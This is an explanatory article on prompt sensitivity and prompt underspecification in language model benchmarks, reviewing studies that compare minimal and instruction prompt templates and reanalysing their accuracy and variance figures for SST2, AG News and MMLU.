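# Prompt underspecification and prompt sensitivity in language models: how minimal and instruction prompts change accuracy and variance

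## What are prompt sensitivity and prompt underspecification?

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a language model's answers, or in its accuracy on a test, when someone rewords the prompt without changing the intended task. It matters when reading benchmark scores because evaluators put each test question into a prompt template, a fixed text with a slot for the question, and another evaluator could reasonably have written a different one. Prompt underspecification means that the template leaves out information a reader would need to identify the intended task or answer. Researchers disagree about how much of prompt sensitivity comes from underspecification.

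In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) used twenty prompt templates to have models label sentences as positive or negative. The sentences came from SST2, a standard collection drawn from film reviews. One template would follow a review such as "A warm, funny film with two superb leads" (an invented example) with the words "My feedback to the film is", for the model to continue. Another opens with "Determine sentiment of the sentence using following options: negative; positive", tells the model to use only those two options, and then gives the review followed by "Sentiment:".

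Pecher and colleagues distinguish minimal prompts from instruction prompts. Their minimal prompt gives the review followed only by "My feedback to the film is". It doesn't mention sentiment or list "negative" and "positive" as the possible answers, so a person reading it wouldn't know it was a test and could reasonably continue with "that I laughed all the way through" or "four stars out of five". The instruction prompt opens with "Determine sentiment" and allows only "negative" or "positive" as an answer.

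### From a prompt to a score

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that it comes next. It first gives each token *t* a raw number, the logit $z_t$, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(t \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

To write a text, the model picks a token, appends it to the prompt and computes the probabilities afresh.

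What a language model tends to write after a prompt depends on its training. A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on this further training, shows how one model of each kind responds to "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar, much like a scraped web page. The instruction-tuned model, Tülu 3 405B, writes two sentences on Bush's presidency and stops. For a base model, a prompt is the start of a document, so a film review given as a prompt could be continued in many ways.

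An evaluator can also put a few solved examples before the test item. If the test item is a new review, the examples might be two reviews each followed by "positive" and two each followed by "negative". These in-context examples don't change the model's parameters. They show the labels and the format without explicitly describing them.

Label-probability scoring is one of two common ways to get a label from a model's output. Without having the model generate any text, the evaluator compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token and picks the label with the larger one. If the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01, the answer is "positive", and the evaluator ignores the remaining 0.97, which the model gave to other tokens. The total probability of the permitted labels, here 0.03, is called the label mass.

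Generation scoring looks for an answer in text the model writes. Pecher and colleagues allow up to 50 tokens and search them for each label as a separate word. If exactly one label appears, it is taken as the model's answer. Otherwise, the item counts as a failure. For example, "that the two leads are superb" fails because it contains no label, although a human reader would take it as praise. "Positive, with nothing negative to add" fails because it contains two labels.

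Such crude methods persist because it is hard to recognise a correct answer in every possible wording. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), written by developers of a widely used software library for testing models, calls this the Key Problem and notes that the best automatic tools for judging whether two wordings are equivalent are themselves language models. Evaluators often avoid the problem by restricting answers to a fixed list, but if the prompt template omits that list, scoring relies on information that the model was not given.

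### Measuring the variation

Suppose an evaluator tries *n* templates on the same *N* test items. The accuracy under template *i* is the share of items that the model gets right:

$$A_i = \frac{\text{number of correct answers under template } i}{N}$$

The mean and the standard deviation across templates are then

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(A_i - \bar{A})^2}$$

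and the spread is the best accuracy minus the worst, $\max_i A_i - \min_i A_i$.

Five invented accuracies of 62%, 70%, 74%, 81% and 88% have a mean of 75%. Their deviations from the mean are −13, −5, −1, 6 and 13 points, and the squares of these deviations add up to 400. Dividing by five gives 80, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 8.9 points. (Some software divides by *n* − 1, which gives exactly 10 here, and papers do not always state which version they use.) The spread is 88 − 62 = 26 points.

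An evaluator who tried only the last template would have reported 88%, and one who tried only the first, 62%. Spread measures this difference directly, but it uses only the highest- and lowest-scoring templates and can only stay level or grow as the evaluator adds more. A spread over five templates is therefore hard to compare fairly with a spread over a hundred. The standard deviation uses every template. Pecher and colleagues report it over ten templates of each type, and *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports it over twelve.

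A low value of either measure does not show that a model is good. A model that labels every review "positive" under every template scores about 50% on a balanced test, with a standard deviation of zero. Accuracy can also stay the same across templates while individual answers change. With two labels, a model can score 75% under each of two templates and still give different answers to half of the reviews, if its mistakes under the two templates don't overlap.

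Often the reader of a benchmark cares less about the score than about which model came first. For this Hua and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation. With *K* models, and $d_k$ the difference between model *k*'s rank under one template and its rank under another,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

If the top two of four models swap places and the other two keep their ranks, the squared rank differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.8. If the order of all four reverses, ρ is −1.

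### What a prompt can leave out

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the definition of underspecification that best fits this subject. A prompt is underspecified if it omits essential requirements, so that "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible". In the paper's example, the developer of a travel assistant has written a detailed prompt that sets the task and a casual tone and rules out handling bookings, but doesn't mention visas. When a traveller asks for a week in China, the assistant may or may not remind them about entry requirements, and either reply complies with the prompt.

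By this definition, whether a prompt is underspecified depends on what it is used for. "My feedback to the film is" would be a fine prompt for a program that writes film blogs, but it is underspecified if an evaluator wants the model to answer with one of two words. An omission isn't always harmful, because a model may correctly guess what the writer wanted. Yang and colleagues found that models often do.

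A prompt can leave several responses open by being ambiguous or incomplete. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by deliberately damaging complete instructions, such as a request to count the lines in a file. In the ambiguous version, the request is for a suitable summary of the file, and a line count is one of several reasonable readings. In the incomplete version, the request identifies the file but not what to produce.

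Surface variation, by contrast, changes how a prompt is written without changing the information in it. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) has clear examples: "Answers" becomes "ANSWERS", a colon becomes a double colon, and "A." becomes "A)". Anyone who could do the task before such a change could still do it afterward.

Papers define underspecification differently. *LHAW* (2026) and *Ambig-SWE* (2025) use the term only for missing information and treat ambiguity as separate. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) calls a request ambiguous if it is unclear which problem the user means, and underspecified if the problem is clear but the facts needed to solve it are missing. By that definition, the film cue would be ambiguous. Yang and colleagues use a broader definition that covers both cases. It suits the dispute over test scores better,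 because the problem there is that several responses are valid, whatever the cause.

People also perform poorly when a prompt is underspecified. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) asked human participants and models to label sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon" X or Y. The hidden rule might concern the animal or the outdoor location, and the two solved examples, one for each label, fit both rules. When the instruction did not name the category, the human participants scored about 50%, the level expected from guessing, on every rule except negation, which they spotted unaided. When the instruction named the category, they scored perfectly on all rules but one. The 50% scores therefore do not show that participants were unable to recognise the categories.

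### How much a prompt can state

Prompts in the literature vary widely in how much they specify. *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) places the two prompt types of Pecher and colleagues at the lower end of this range and adds a third level, the codebook, which is the manual researchers write for human annotators.

| Level | Rough length | What the text supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
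| Cue | 5 words | A phrase to continue | "My feedback to the film is" |
| Task description | 25 words | The task and the permitted labels, often the answer format | "Determine sentiment of the sentence", with the two labels |
| Codebook | 1,000 to 1,500 words | Definitions of each category, background, theory, worked examples | Rules for grading the strategic reasoning in a player's messages |

The lengths are rounded, and length is only a proxy for how much information a prompt contains. Another minimal template, "Considering the details provided, my emotional reaction is", has eight words but contains neither label, while "Positive or negative?" contains both labels in only three words.

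Researchers also use the label "minimal prompt" inconsistently. Çelebi and Penczynski's minimal prompt describes the task in a line, so it belongs with Pecher and colleagues' instruction prompts. Pecher and colleagues' minimal prompts for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, include "Please answer the following question", which is an instruction in the ordinary sense.

### When is a different answer an error?

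Calling a model brittle implies that it handled the same task differently under two templates. That is wrong if the templates conveyed different tasks. For example, among the minimal templates for film reviews, "All in all, the film was" calls for a description of the film, such as "delightful", while "my emotional reaction is" calls for a feeling, such as "delight". A model that changes its answer from one word to the other has followed its prompt, but a scorer that accepts only "positive" will mark both answers wrong.

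Even if the prompt is underspecified, "positive" should be a more likely continuation than "negative" after a glowing review, on almost any reading of "My feedback to the film is". Underspecification can explain why a model writes something else entirely, but it is a weaker explanation for ranking the two labels in the wrong order, which is all that label-probability scoring measures. How well it explains the wrong order depends on whether the order still reflects the review when both probabilities are tiny.

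Of the twenty film templates, the ten instruction templates all list the same two labels and differ mainly in phrases such as "Determine", "Classify" or "Evaluate the tone". The ten minimal templates suggest noticeably different things to write. Comparing the variance of the two sets therefore mixes the effect of how much each template states with the effect of how similar the implied tasks are within a set. These are partly linked, because when a template doesn't state the task, the model has to infer it from the wording. But ten minimal templates that differed only in punctuation might have quite a different variance.

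Even a paraphrase meant to preserve a prompt's meaning can change the task. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tests reworded instructions for LLM judges, which are language models that grade the output of other models. Three people rated each pair of versions for whether both required the same evaluation, and the average was 76 out of 100, which is high but short of full equivalence. For example, one version has the judge decide whether a reply is "understandable", and another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A reply that makes sense only on the third reading is understandable but arguably not easy to comprehend. The paper also cites earlier work in which paraphrasing guidelines lowered agreement between human annotators from 0.81 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement, although the annotators had confirmed that the task was the same. Since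 some variation under rewording is normal in people, it would be unreasonable to expect none from a model.

The spread in scores across versions of a prompt is a fair measure of robustness when every version contains the same information. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), which studies models that play participants in behavioural experiments, comes close to meeting this condition. Its three prompt versions give the same details about the participant as a bullet list, within a sentence or as an indented block, with the role and the task reworded to match. The spread in the study's score stayed within 13.3 percentage points.

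### The hypothesis and its rivals

Pecher and colleagues argue that a significant part of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature comes from underspecified prompts. They think the models can do the task but produce the wrong output because the prompt doesn't specify what the output should be. To test this, an evaluator can add the task and the labels to a template while keeping the model and scoring method the same. If the hypothesis is right, mean accuracy should rise and the standard deviation should fall. Their results fit this prediction in many settings, but go the opposite way in some.

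Hua and colleagues attribute most prompt sensitivity to rigid scoring. A model may give the right answer under every template but word it slightly differently, and a scorer that accepts only one form will mark some of those answers wrong when a human reader would accept them all. If they are right, most of the variation should disappear when an LLM judge scores the answers and the prompts and model stay the same.

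The other rival explanation is that prompt sensitivity comes from weak models. If so, a more capable model should vary less under the same prompts. Tamkin and colleagues provide some limited evidence for this. Several models without training on human feedback often produced letters such as Z, even though the instruction allowed only X and Y. The instruction fully stated the output format, so a missing format cannot explain those answers. Çelebi and Penczynski combine this explanation with the hypothesis of Pecher and colleagues, attributing brittleness to underspecified prompts, small models, or both.

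All three causes can be at work in one experiment. A bare cue tends to produce free text, which string matching handles worst, and a base model is prone to ramble with any prompt. If a study finds a large spread using bare cues, a small base model and string matching, we can't tell from that result which of the three causes explains the spread.

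## Did the studies that established prompt sensitivity use underspecified prompts?

Some of the studies that established prompt sensitivity used underspecified prompts, but fewer than Pecher and colleagues suggest. They list seven papers, including three well-known studies of prompt sensitivity, as using prompts without any task description or instruction. But every prompt in one of those three studies opens with an instruction, and most of the classification prompts in another list the permitted answers. Pecher and colleagues also name five papers that stated the task properly and still found large effects.

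All but two of the early studies of prompt sensitivity discussed here appeared before 2025. They tested models such as GPT-3 and LLaMA-2, which are now several generations old, so their figures shouldn't be read as estimates for current models. The studies still matter because the belief that language models are brittle rests largely on them.

### Where minimal templates came from

Pecher and colleagues trace minimal templates to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. The paper showed that the model could do many tasks from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. Some of its templates included instructions and others were minimal. Word puzzles came with the instruction "Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word", while trivia questions had only "Q:" before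 the question and "A:" after it. For translation from English into German, the template was the English sentence followed by an equals sign.

They used that equals sign only when the prompt also contained solved examples. Without examples, they wrote a question that named the target language. They typically provided between 10 and 100 examples. After twenty English sentences, each followed by its German translation, a reader would know what to write next, so the prompt as a whole wasn't necessarily underspecified even though the template was bare. Later researchers kept the bare templates but often used eight, four, or no examples.

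Brown and colleagues also gave an early account of underspecification. In the LAMBADA test, a model has to supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage shows that the sentence must end there, so a language model also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. GPT-3 scored 76.2% without solved examples. When Brown and colleagues marked the missing word with a blank and put solved examples before the passage, accuracy rose to 86.4%. The new format helped only when there were enough examples and the model was capable enough to use them. With one example, GPT-3 scored 72.5%, lower than with none, and the smallest model in the GPT-3 family did almost 20% worse with the new format.

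### Bare templates with a handful of examples

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), the first of the well-known sensitivity studies, came a year later. It tested GPT-3 in three sizes, along with the older GPT-2, and used label-probability scoring for classification. In its most striking result, reordering the four examples in the prompt could move the accuracy of the smallest of the three GPT-3 models on SST2 film reviews from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

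The standard template for that task was "Review:" and "Sentiment:", with no instruction and no list of labels. The template for news topics was similarly bare. But the templates for the other four classification tasks included the possible answers. The prompt for TREC, which sorts questions by the type of answer they need, opened with an instruction to classify the questions and listed all six types. The prompt for DBPedia, a set of short encyclopedia articles, listed all 14 categories. CB and RTE test whether a statement follows from a text, and each question ended with the permitted answers, such as "True or False?"

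This allows a rough comparison that Zhao and colleagues did not make. They tried five sets of four examples for each task and reported the standard deviation of accuracy across the sets. With the smallest GPT-3, it was 10.2 points for film reviews and 8.3 for news, the two tasks with bare templates. It was 11.5 for TREC, 12.8 for DBPedia and 11.9 for CB, all of which had the labels in the prompt. (RTE had only 1.4, but the model scored 44% there, below chance.) The tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of labels, so these figures can't isolate the effect of an instruction. Still, if missing instructions were the main source of the instability, accuracy should have varied more on film reviews and news, but it varied less on them than on TREC, DBPedia and CB.

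The DBPedia results fit the hypothesis poorly for another reason. When the prompt stated the task and all 14 categories but gave no examples, the largest GPT-3 model classified 22% of the articles correctly. Adding one example raised this to 79.3%. The prompt already contained the task and the labels, so the example must have helped in some other way, perhaps by showing the model where and how to write the answer. A person could have followed the instruction without an example, but GPT-3, which had not been trained to follow instructions, often failed to.

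Zhao and colleagues blamed the instability on the model's tendency to favour labels that appeared often in the prompt, appeared near its end, or were common in the training text. They corrected for this tendency with a method called contextual calibration.

*Mind Your Format*, by Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), best fits Pecher and colleagues' description. Its templates combine four interchangeable parts: the words before the input, the words around the label, and two kinds of separator. None of the 216 templates for SST2, or the 168 for each of three other classification tasks, contains an instruction or a list of labels. They tested 21 models with up to 70 billion parameters, again with label-probability scoring, and combined ten random templates with each of three sets of examples. Even for the largest models, the standard deviation reached 35% of the mean. For instance, LLaMA-2-13B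 given four examples averaged 41% on TREC, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

Some of the templates that Voronov and colleagues tested hint at the task by putting "Sentiment:" before the label, while others use an uninformative word such as "output:". If missing information caused most of the variation, the uninformative wordings should have done consistently worse. Voronov and colleagues looked for template parts that did consistently worse and could be dropped, but found none. Some parts that generally did poorly even formed an excellent template when combined. Perhaps the solved examples had already made the task clear, so the extra hint was redundant. The best templates for one model also didn't reliably work well for another, even within the same model family.

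### Changing only the format

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) aimed to measure surface variation alone. They wrote a grammar that generates prompt formats from fields. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. A spacer, such as a line break or a comma, joins the fields. Multiple-choice options also have a numbering style (A and B, or I and II) and a wrapper, as in "(A)" or "[A]".

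Two formats are equivalent under this grammar if they have the same structure and the same descriptors, ignoring capital letters. "Passage:" can become "PASSAGE" followed by a dash, but it can't become "Text:". The full prompt is then

$$\text{inst} \; c \; p(D_1) \; c \; \cdots \; c \; p(D_n) \; c \; p(D_{n+1})$$

where *inst* is the task instruction, *c* is a spacer, *p* is the format, $D_1$ to $D_n$ are solved examples and $D_{n+1}$ is the test item with its answer left blank. Sclar and colleagues kept the instruction, the examples and their order fixed for each task. The one exception is that when a format renumbered the options from A and B to I and II, their software made the same change in the instruction.

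They applied this to 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection with human-written instructions, and tested three sizes of LLaMA-2, Falcon-7B with and without instruction tuning, and GPT-3.5-Turbo. With ten random formats per task and label-probability scoring, the median spread was 7.5 points. In a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting, and the largest difference they report for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. When they instead checked whether the generated text began with the right answer, the median spread was between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model.

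One task was to classify a passage by whether it involved a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. With colons after "passage" and "answer", accuracy was 4.3%, far below the 25% expected from random guessing among four labels. Removing the colons raised it to 82.6%. But when answers were scored by the start of the generated text, removing the colons lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 33.2%. Results like this make it easier to see why Hua and colleagues suspect the scoring.

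Ten formats give only a lower bound on the spread, and testing hundreds of formats on every item is expensive. Sclar and colleagues' tool, FormatSpread, therefore spends most of its effort on formats that look extreme. For each format *i*, it counts the items tested so far, $N_i$, and the correct answers, $S_i$, and draws a plausible accuracy at random:

$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_i + S_i,\; \beta_i + N_i - S_i)$$

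Here $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ encode a starting guess. A format's draws vary widely when it has had few tests and move closer to its observed accuracy as tests accumulate. The tool tests the next small batch of items on the format with the highest draw, updates the counts and repeats. It uses half its budget to find the best format this way and the other half to find the worst, by picking the lowest draw. Over 320 formats, the median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B with one example and 6.4 points for GPT-3.5, which had a maximum of 56.2.

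How well a format worked with one model barely predicted how well it worked with another. When one format beat another with LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so with LLaMA-2-13B 57.5% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the figure was 61.1%. The choice of format can therefore change which model scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points under a different format.

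### Were these prompts underspecified?

Pecher and colleagues wrongly include Sclar and colleagues among the researchers whose prompts "do not contain any task description or instructions". The formula above starts with an instruction, and Sclar and colleagues say again in their description of the experiments that they put each task's instruction before the examples. They also print an illustrative prompt in full, and its first sentence gives both the task, which is to decide which of two words came first in a sentence, and the permitted answers, A or B.

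The mistake is easy to make because the results tables show only the formats, and without the instruction, "Passage:" followed by "Answer:" looks like a minimal prompt. Pecher and colleagues cite the study as a source for their own minimal prompts. The mistake doesn't affect their experiment, since they print the templates they compared. But it weakens their reading of the earlier literature, because very large format effects also occurred when the prompt stated the task and included one or five solved examples.

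The instructions may still have left something open, since an instruction can describe a task without specifying exactly how to write the label. But under label-probability scoring, a model can't lose points for adding a full stop or a sentence of explanation. Any omission in an instruction was also present in every format of that task.

Sclar and colleagues also measured how often the generated text matched any permitted answer, right or wrong. The correlation between this share and accuracy was 0.64 to 0.76 for LLaMA-2 and at least 0.93 for Falcon. Low accuracy therefore often went with a failure to give any permitted answer, a failure that Pecher and colleagues attribute to missing instructions. The correlation pools tasks and formats, so part of it may come from hard tasks rather than bad formats.

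### Varying a fully stated task

The five studies that Pecher and colleagues consider well specified vary more than punctuation. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) paraphrased the instructions themselves, which changed both the models' scores and their ranking. The study covered more than 6.5 million test instances, 20 models and 39 tasks, according to Sadrieh's (2026) master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*.

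In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Sanvito and colleagues (2025) defined two measures for individual predictions in text classification. The first is how much predictions change when the prompt is rephrased, which can be measured without correct answers. The second is how much predictions vary among items of the same class. Pecher and colleagues modelled their instruction prompts partly on this work and on *When Benchmarks are Targets*, a study of leaderboards by Alzahrani and colleagues (2024). Both groups had found sensitivity while using the kind of prompt that Pecher and colleagues recommend.

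The table's entries for the other studies in this group follow the descriptions by Pecher and colleagues and by Sadrieh. Salinas and Morstatter (2024) wrote *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, and Habba and colleagues (2025) built DOVE, a large dataset of model predictions under many prompt variations.

| Study | Task information in the prompt | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
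| Zhao and colleagues | Labels listed in four of six classification tasks | Examples, their order, template | 54% to 93% from order alone |
| Sclar and colleagues | Instruction and examples | Format only | Median spread 7.5 points, up to 76 |
| Voronov and colleagues | Examples only | Template and examples | Standard deviation up to 35% of the mean |
| Mizrahi and colleagues | Instruction | Wording of the instruction | Scores and rankings changed |
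| Salinas and Morstatter | Instruction and labels | Small edits such as separators, spacing and capitals | Significant changes in performance |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Instruction and labels | Labels and order of options | Rankings changed |
| Errica and colleagues | Instruction and labels | Wording of the prompt | Predictions changed |
| Habba and colleagues | Instruction and labels | Delimiters, numbering, wording and examples together | Scores and rankings changed |

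Pecher and colleagues acknowledge these results but note that they often come from larger changes to the prompt. This objection is fair for studies that used paraphrases, since a paraphrase can alter the task, but weak for studies that changed spacing or capitalization.

### What underspecification can and cannot explain

The hypothesis has its best early support in a study that rarely features in this debate. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, compared a bare prompt, which was just the test sentence followed by the label, with one that added a question and numbered answers, such as "(0) unacceptable, or (1) acceptable". They altered the test sentence rather than the template. With *n* altered versions of a sentence, and $f_m$ the number of times the model gave its most common answer, their measure is

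$$s = 1 - \frac{f_m}{n+1}$$

If the model gives the same answer to seven of ten versions, including the original, *s* is 0.3. Sensitivity was lower with the prompt that included the question, and sensitivity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.88 across models and prompts.

Lu and colleagues also tested prompts that contained the answer, with sentences such as "The answer is 0." Two Flan-T5 models still failed. They found that the larger one tended to answer in words instead of numbers unless the prompt had an explicit instruction or a list of options. It was marked wrong for the form of its answers, which is the problem Pecher and colleagues describe.

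Underspecification could also explain part of the variation in Voronov and colleagues' results and in the film and news tasks of Zhao and colleagues. The size of the effects is weak evidence for this. Sclar and colleagues gave LLaMA-2-7B instructions and one example, and found a median standard deviation of about 4 points across 500 formats. Without instructions, LLaMA-2-13B had standard deviations of 9 and 14 points on two of Voronov and colleagues' tasks, even though it is larger and was given four examples. But Voronov and colleagues used different tasks and varied the examples and wording as well as the punctuation, so the gap may have little to do with instructions.

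The underspecification hypothesis can't explain why a colon matters at all. Every format of a task in Sclar and colleagues' study contains the same information, as does every ordering of the same four examples in Zhao and colleagues' study. A missing instruction might increase the spread by making a model rely more heavily on such details, but it can't explain why one format beats another. Sadrieh's results support the same conclusion. Across four models, a single template was rarely the best or worst for all test items, and the interaction between template and item accounted for 54% of the variability per item. A template that left out the task should do worse on most items.

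Sclar and colleagues' results show that stating the task doesn't remove format effects. It may still make them smaller, but none of the three studies with detailed figures tested this by running the same format changes both with and without an instruction.

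## Do instruction prompts raise accuracy and lower variance?

Instruction prompts often raise accuracy and often lower variance, but they don't reliably do both. When Pecher and colleagues scored base models by label probability, instruction templates lowered accuracy in five of the nine combinations of model and dataset. When they scored the models' generated text, instructions raised accuracy greatly, but the base models' results on film reviews varied much more from template to template. The most striking improvement from instructions, on MMLU, may have occurred more because the minimal prompts lacked an answer cue than because they lacked an instruction.

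### The comparison

They assembled ten minimal and ten instruction templates for each of three datasets: SST2, MMLU, and AG News. AG News is a collection of news articles on four topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology). Random guessing would score about 50% on SST2 and 25% on the other two.

| Dataset | A minimal template | From an instruction template |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 | "In summary, the film was" | "Decide whether the sentiment of the sentence is: negative or positive." |
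| AG News | "Its category is" | "Determine topic of the sentence using following options: world; sports; business; technology" |
| MMLU | "Everything points to" | "Pick the best option and reply with only the corresponding letter" |

Most minimal templates put the test item first, followed by a phrase for the model to continue. Every instruction template states the task before the item and ends with "Sentiment:", "Topic:" or "Answer:". When Pecher and colleagues couldn't find ten sufficiently different templates in earlier studies, they had GPT-4o write more from examples. They did this mostly for the instruction templates.

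The experiments used base and instruction-tuned versions of three Meta models: LLaMA-3.2-3B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and LLaMA-2-13B. The last number in each name is the size in billions of parameters. The models always output the most probable next token, so the differences between templates can't come from random sampling.

### The results

The table gives the mean accuracy over ten templates for a selection of settings, with the standard deviation in brackets.

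| Model | Scoring | Dataset | Minimal | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1, base | Label probability | SST2 | 69.21 (7.25) | 85.37 (4.28) |
| LLaMA-3.1, base | Label probability | MMLU | 43.63 (14.39) | 57.01 (0.6) |
| LLaMA-3.2, base | Label probability | SST2 | 82.6 (5.06) | 77.59 (11.89) |
| LLaMA-3.1, base | Generation | SST2 | 4.13 (3.56) | 72.72 (21.27) |
| LLaMA-3.1, base | Generation | AG News | 3.46 (6.84) | 50.84 (9.43) |
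| LLaMA-3.2, base | Generation | SST2 | 1.23 (1.64) | 64.33 (10.39) |
| LLaMA-3.1, tuned | Label probability | MMLU | 51.24 (20.67) | 68.86 (0.73) |
| LLaMA-3.1, tuned | Generation | SST2 | 14.22 (15.43) | 91.26 (1.25) |
| LLaMA-3.1, tuned | Generation | AG News | 8.6 (14.24) | 68.02 (5.22) |

The first two rows match what the underspecification hypothesis predicts. With instructions, mean accuracy rises by 16 points on SST2 and 13 on MMLU, and the deviation falls on both. On MMLU it falls to only 0.6 points, so the choice among the ten instruction templates hardly matters.

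The third row shows the opposite result. With instructions, base LLaMA-3.2 was less accurate on film reviews (SST2), and its accuracy varied more than twice as much. LLaMA-2 also did worse on SST2 with instructions, and all three base models did worse on AG News. Pecher and colleagues write that the standard deviation was higher in these cases too. That is true of SST2, but their own figures show that on AG News, instructions lowered the base models' standard deviations as well as their accuracy.

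Under generation scoring, the minimal templates scored far below chance because a free continuation that contains neither label counts as a failure. An instruction that lists "negative" and "positive" gives the model the words the scorer will search for, so a large rise in accuracy was almost guaranteed. The rise from 4.13% to 72.72% is good evidence that minimal templates don't work with this scoring method, but it is only weak evidence of how well the model judges film reviews.

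The low deviation of the minimal templates in that row isn't a sign of robustness either. If ten accuracies average 4.13%, the largest possible standard deviation comes from one template scoring 41.3% and nine scoring zero:

$$s_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{41.3^2}{10} - 4.13^2} \approx 12.4$$

A deviation of 21.27 was therefore arithmetically impossible with the minimal templates. Scores near zero have little room to vary, so the increase in deviation shouldn't count against instructions the way the LLaMA-3.2 result under label-probability scoring does.

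But 21.27 is still a very large deviation for ten templates that all name the task and both labels. The tuned version of the same model had a deviation of 1.25 with the same templates and scorer, so missing information can't explain the difference. The base model presumably failed to follow some of the instructions.

### Where the MMLU variance comes from

The most impressive variance result in the study is the fall in deviation from 14.39 to 0.6 on MMLU. Pecher and colleagues split each set of ten templates into two groups, by whether the template gave the labels more or less probability than the set's average. For base LLaMA-3.1 on MMLU, the minimal templates above the average had a mean accuracy of 52.72% and a deviation of 4.55. Those below it had a mean of 22.43% and a deviation of 0.19.

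They don't state how many templates fell in each group, but the overall mean of 43.63% reveals it. If *w* is the share of templates in the higher group, then

$$52.72\,w + 22.43\,(1-w) = 43.63$$

which gives *w* = 0.70, or seven templates against three. The variance across all ten is the variance between the groups plus the average variance within them:

$$s^2 = \underbrace{0.7 \times 0.3 \times (52.72 - 22.43)^2}_{\text{between groups: } 192.7} + \underbrace{0.7 \times 4.55^2 + 0.3 \times 0.19^2}_{\text{within groups: } 14.5}$$

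The total variance is 207.2, and its square root is 14.39, which exactly matches the published standard deviation. About 93% of the variance therefore comes from the gap between the seven templates that worked and the three that didn't. The model's score mostly took one of two values, so calling it "sensitive to the prompt" is misleading if that suggests a score that drifts with every rewording.

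The three failing templates did slightly worse than guessing and had almost identical scores. A model that chose nearly the same letter for every question would produce this pattern, though the published figures don't include the letters the tested model chose.

Three of the ten minimal MMLU templates lack an answer cue and end in a line break. One is just the question, another introduces it with "Here is a question with several possible answers", and the third with "Review the choices below and determine the best fit". The other seven end with a phrase that calls for an answer, such as "Answer:" or "I think it is". The three templates without a cue may be the three that failed, since the counts match and a base model might well follow a line break with a heading or another question instead of a letter. This is only an inference, because Pecher and colleagues don't publish accuracies for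 individual templates.

If the three minimal templates failed because they lacked an answer cue, the MMLU result is weaker evidence that instructions themselves raise accuracy. One of the three, "Review the choices below and determine the best fit", failed even though it states the task. All ten instruction templates end in "Answer:", so switching to them also supplied the missing cue. The seven minimal templates that worked averaged 52.72%, against 57.01% for the instruction templates. Of the total gain of 13.4 points, about 9 would then come from fixing the three failures and only about 4 from everything else in the instructions. A missing cue is still underspecification in the broad sense, because it leaves open what should come next, but an evaluator could fix it by adding one word.

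The other two base models provide some support for this reading. The next table gives each group's mean accuracy under label-probability scoring, where "high" and "low" refer to label probability.

| Base model | Dataset | Minimal, high | Minimal, low | Instruction, high | Instruction, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | SST2 | 74.18 | 61.75 | 86.96 | 79.01 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | MMLU | 52.72 | 22.43 | 57.23 | 56.12 |
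| LLaMA-3.1 | AG News | 74.98 | 65.89 | 65.7 | 56.22 |
| LLaMA-3.2 | SST2 | 85.45 | 75.96 | 84.26 | 62.04 |
| LLaMA-3.2 | MMLU | 45.46 | 24.18 | 45.52 | 43.21 |
| LLaMA-3.2 | AG News | 72.34 | 53.51 | 46.69 | 33.87 |
| LLaMA-2 | SST2 | 78.83 | 67.97 | 78.84 | 60.92 |
| LLaMA-2 | MMLU | 47.46 | 22.86 | 42.68 | 39.02 |
| LLaMA-2 | AG News | 65.04 | 49.77 | 51.92 | 45.71 |

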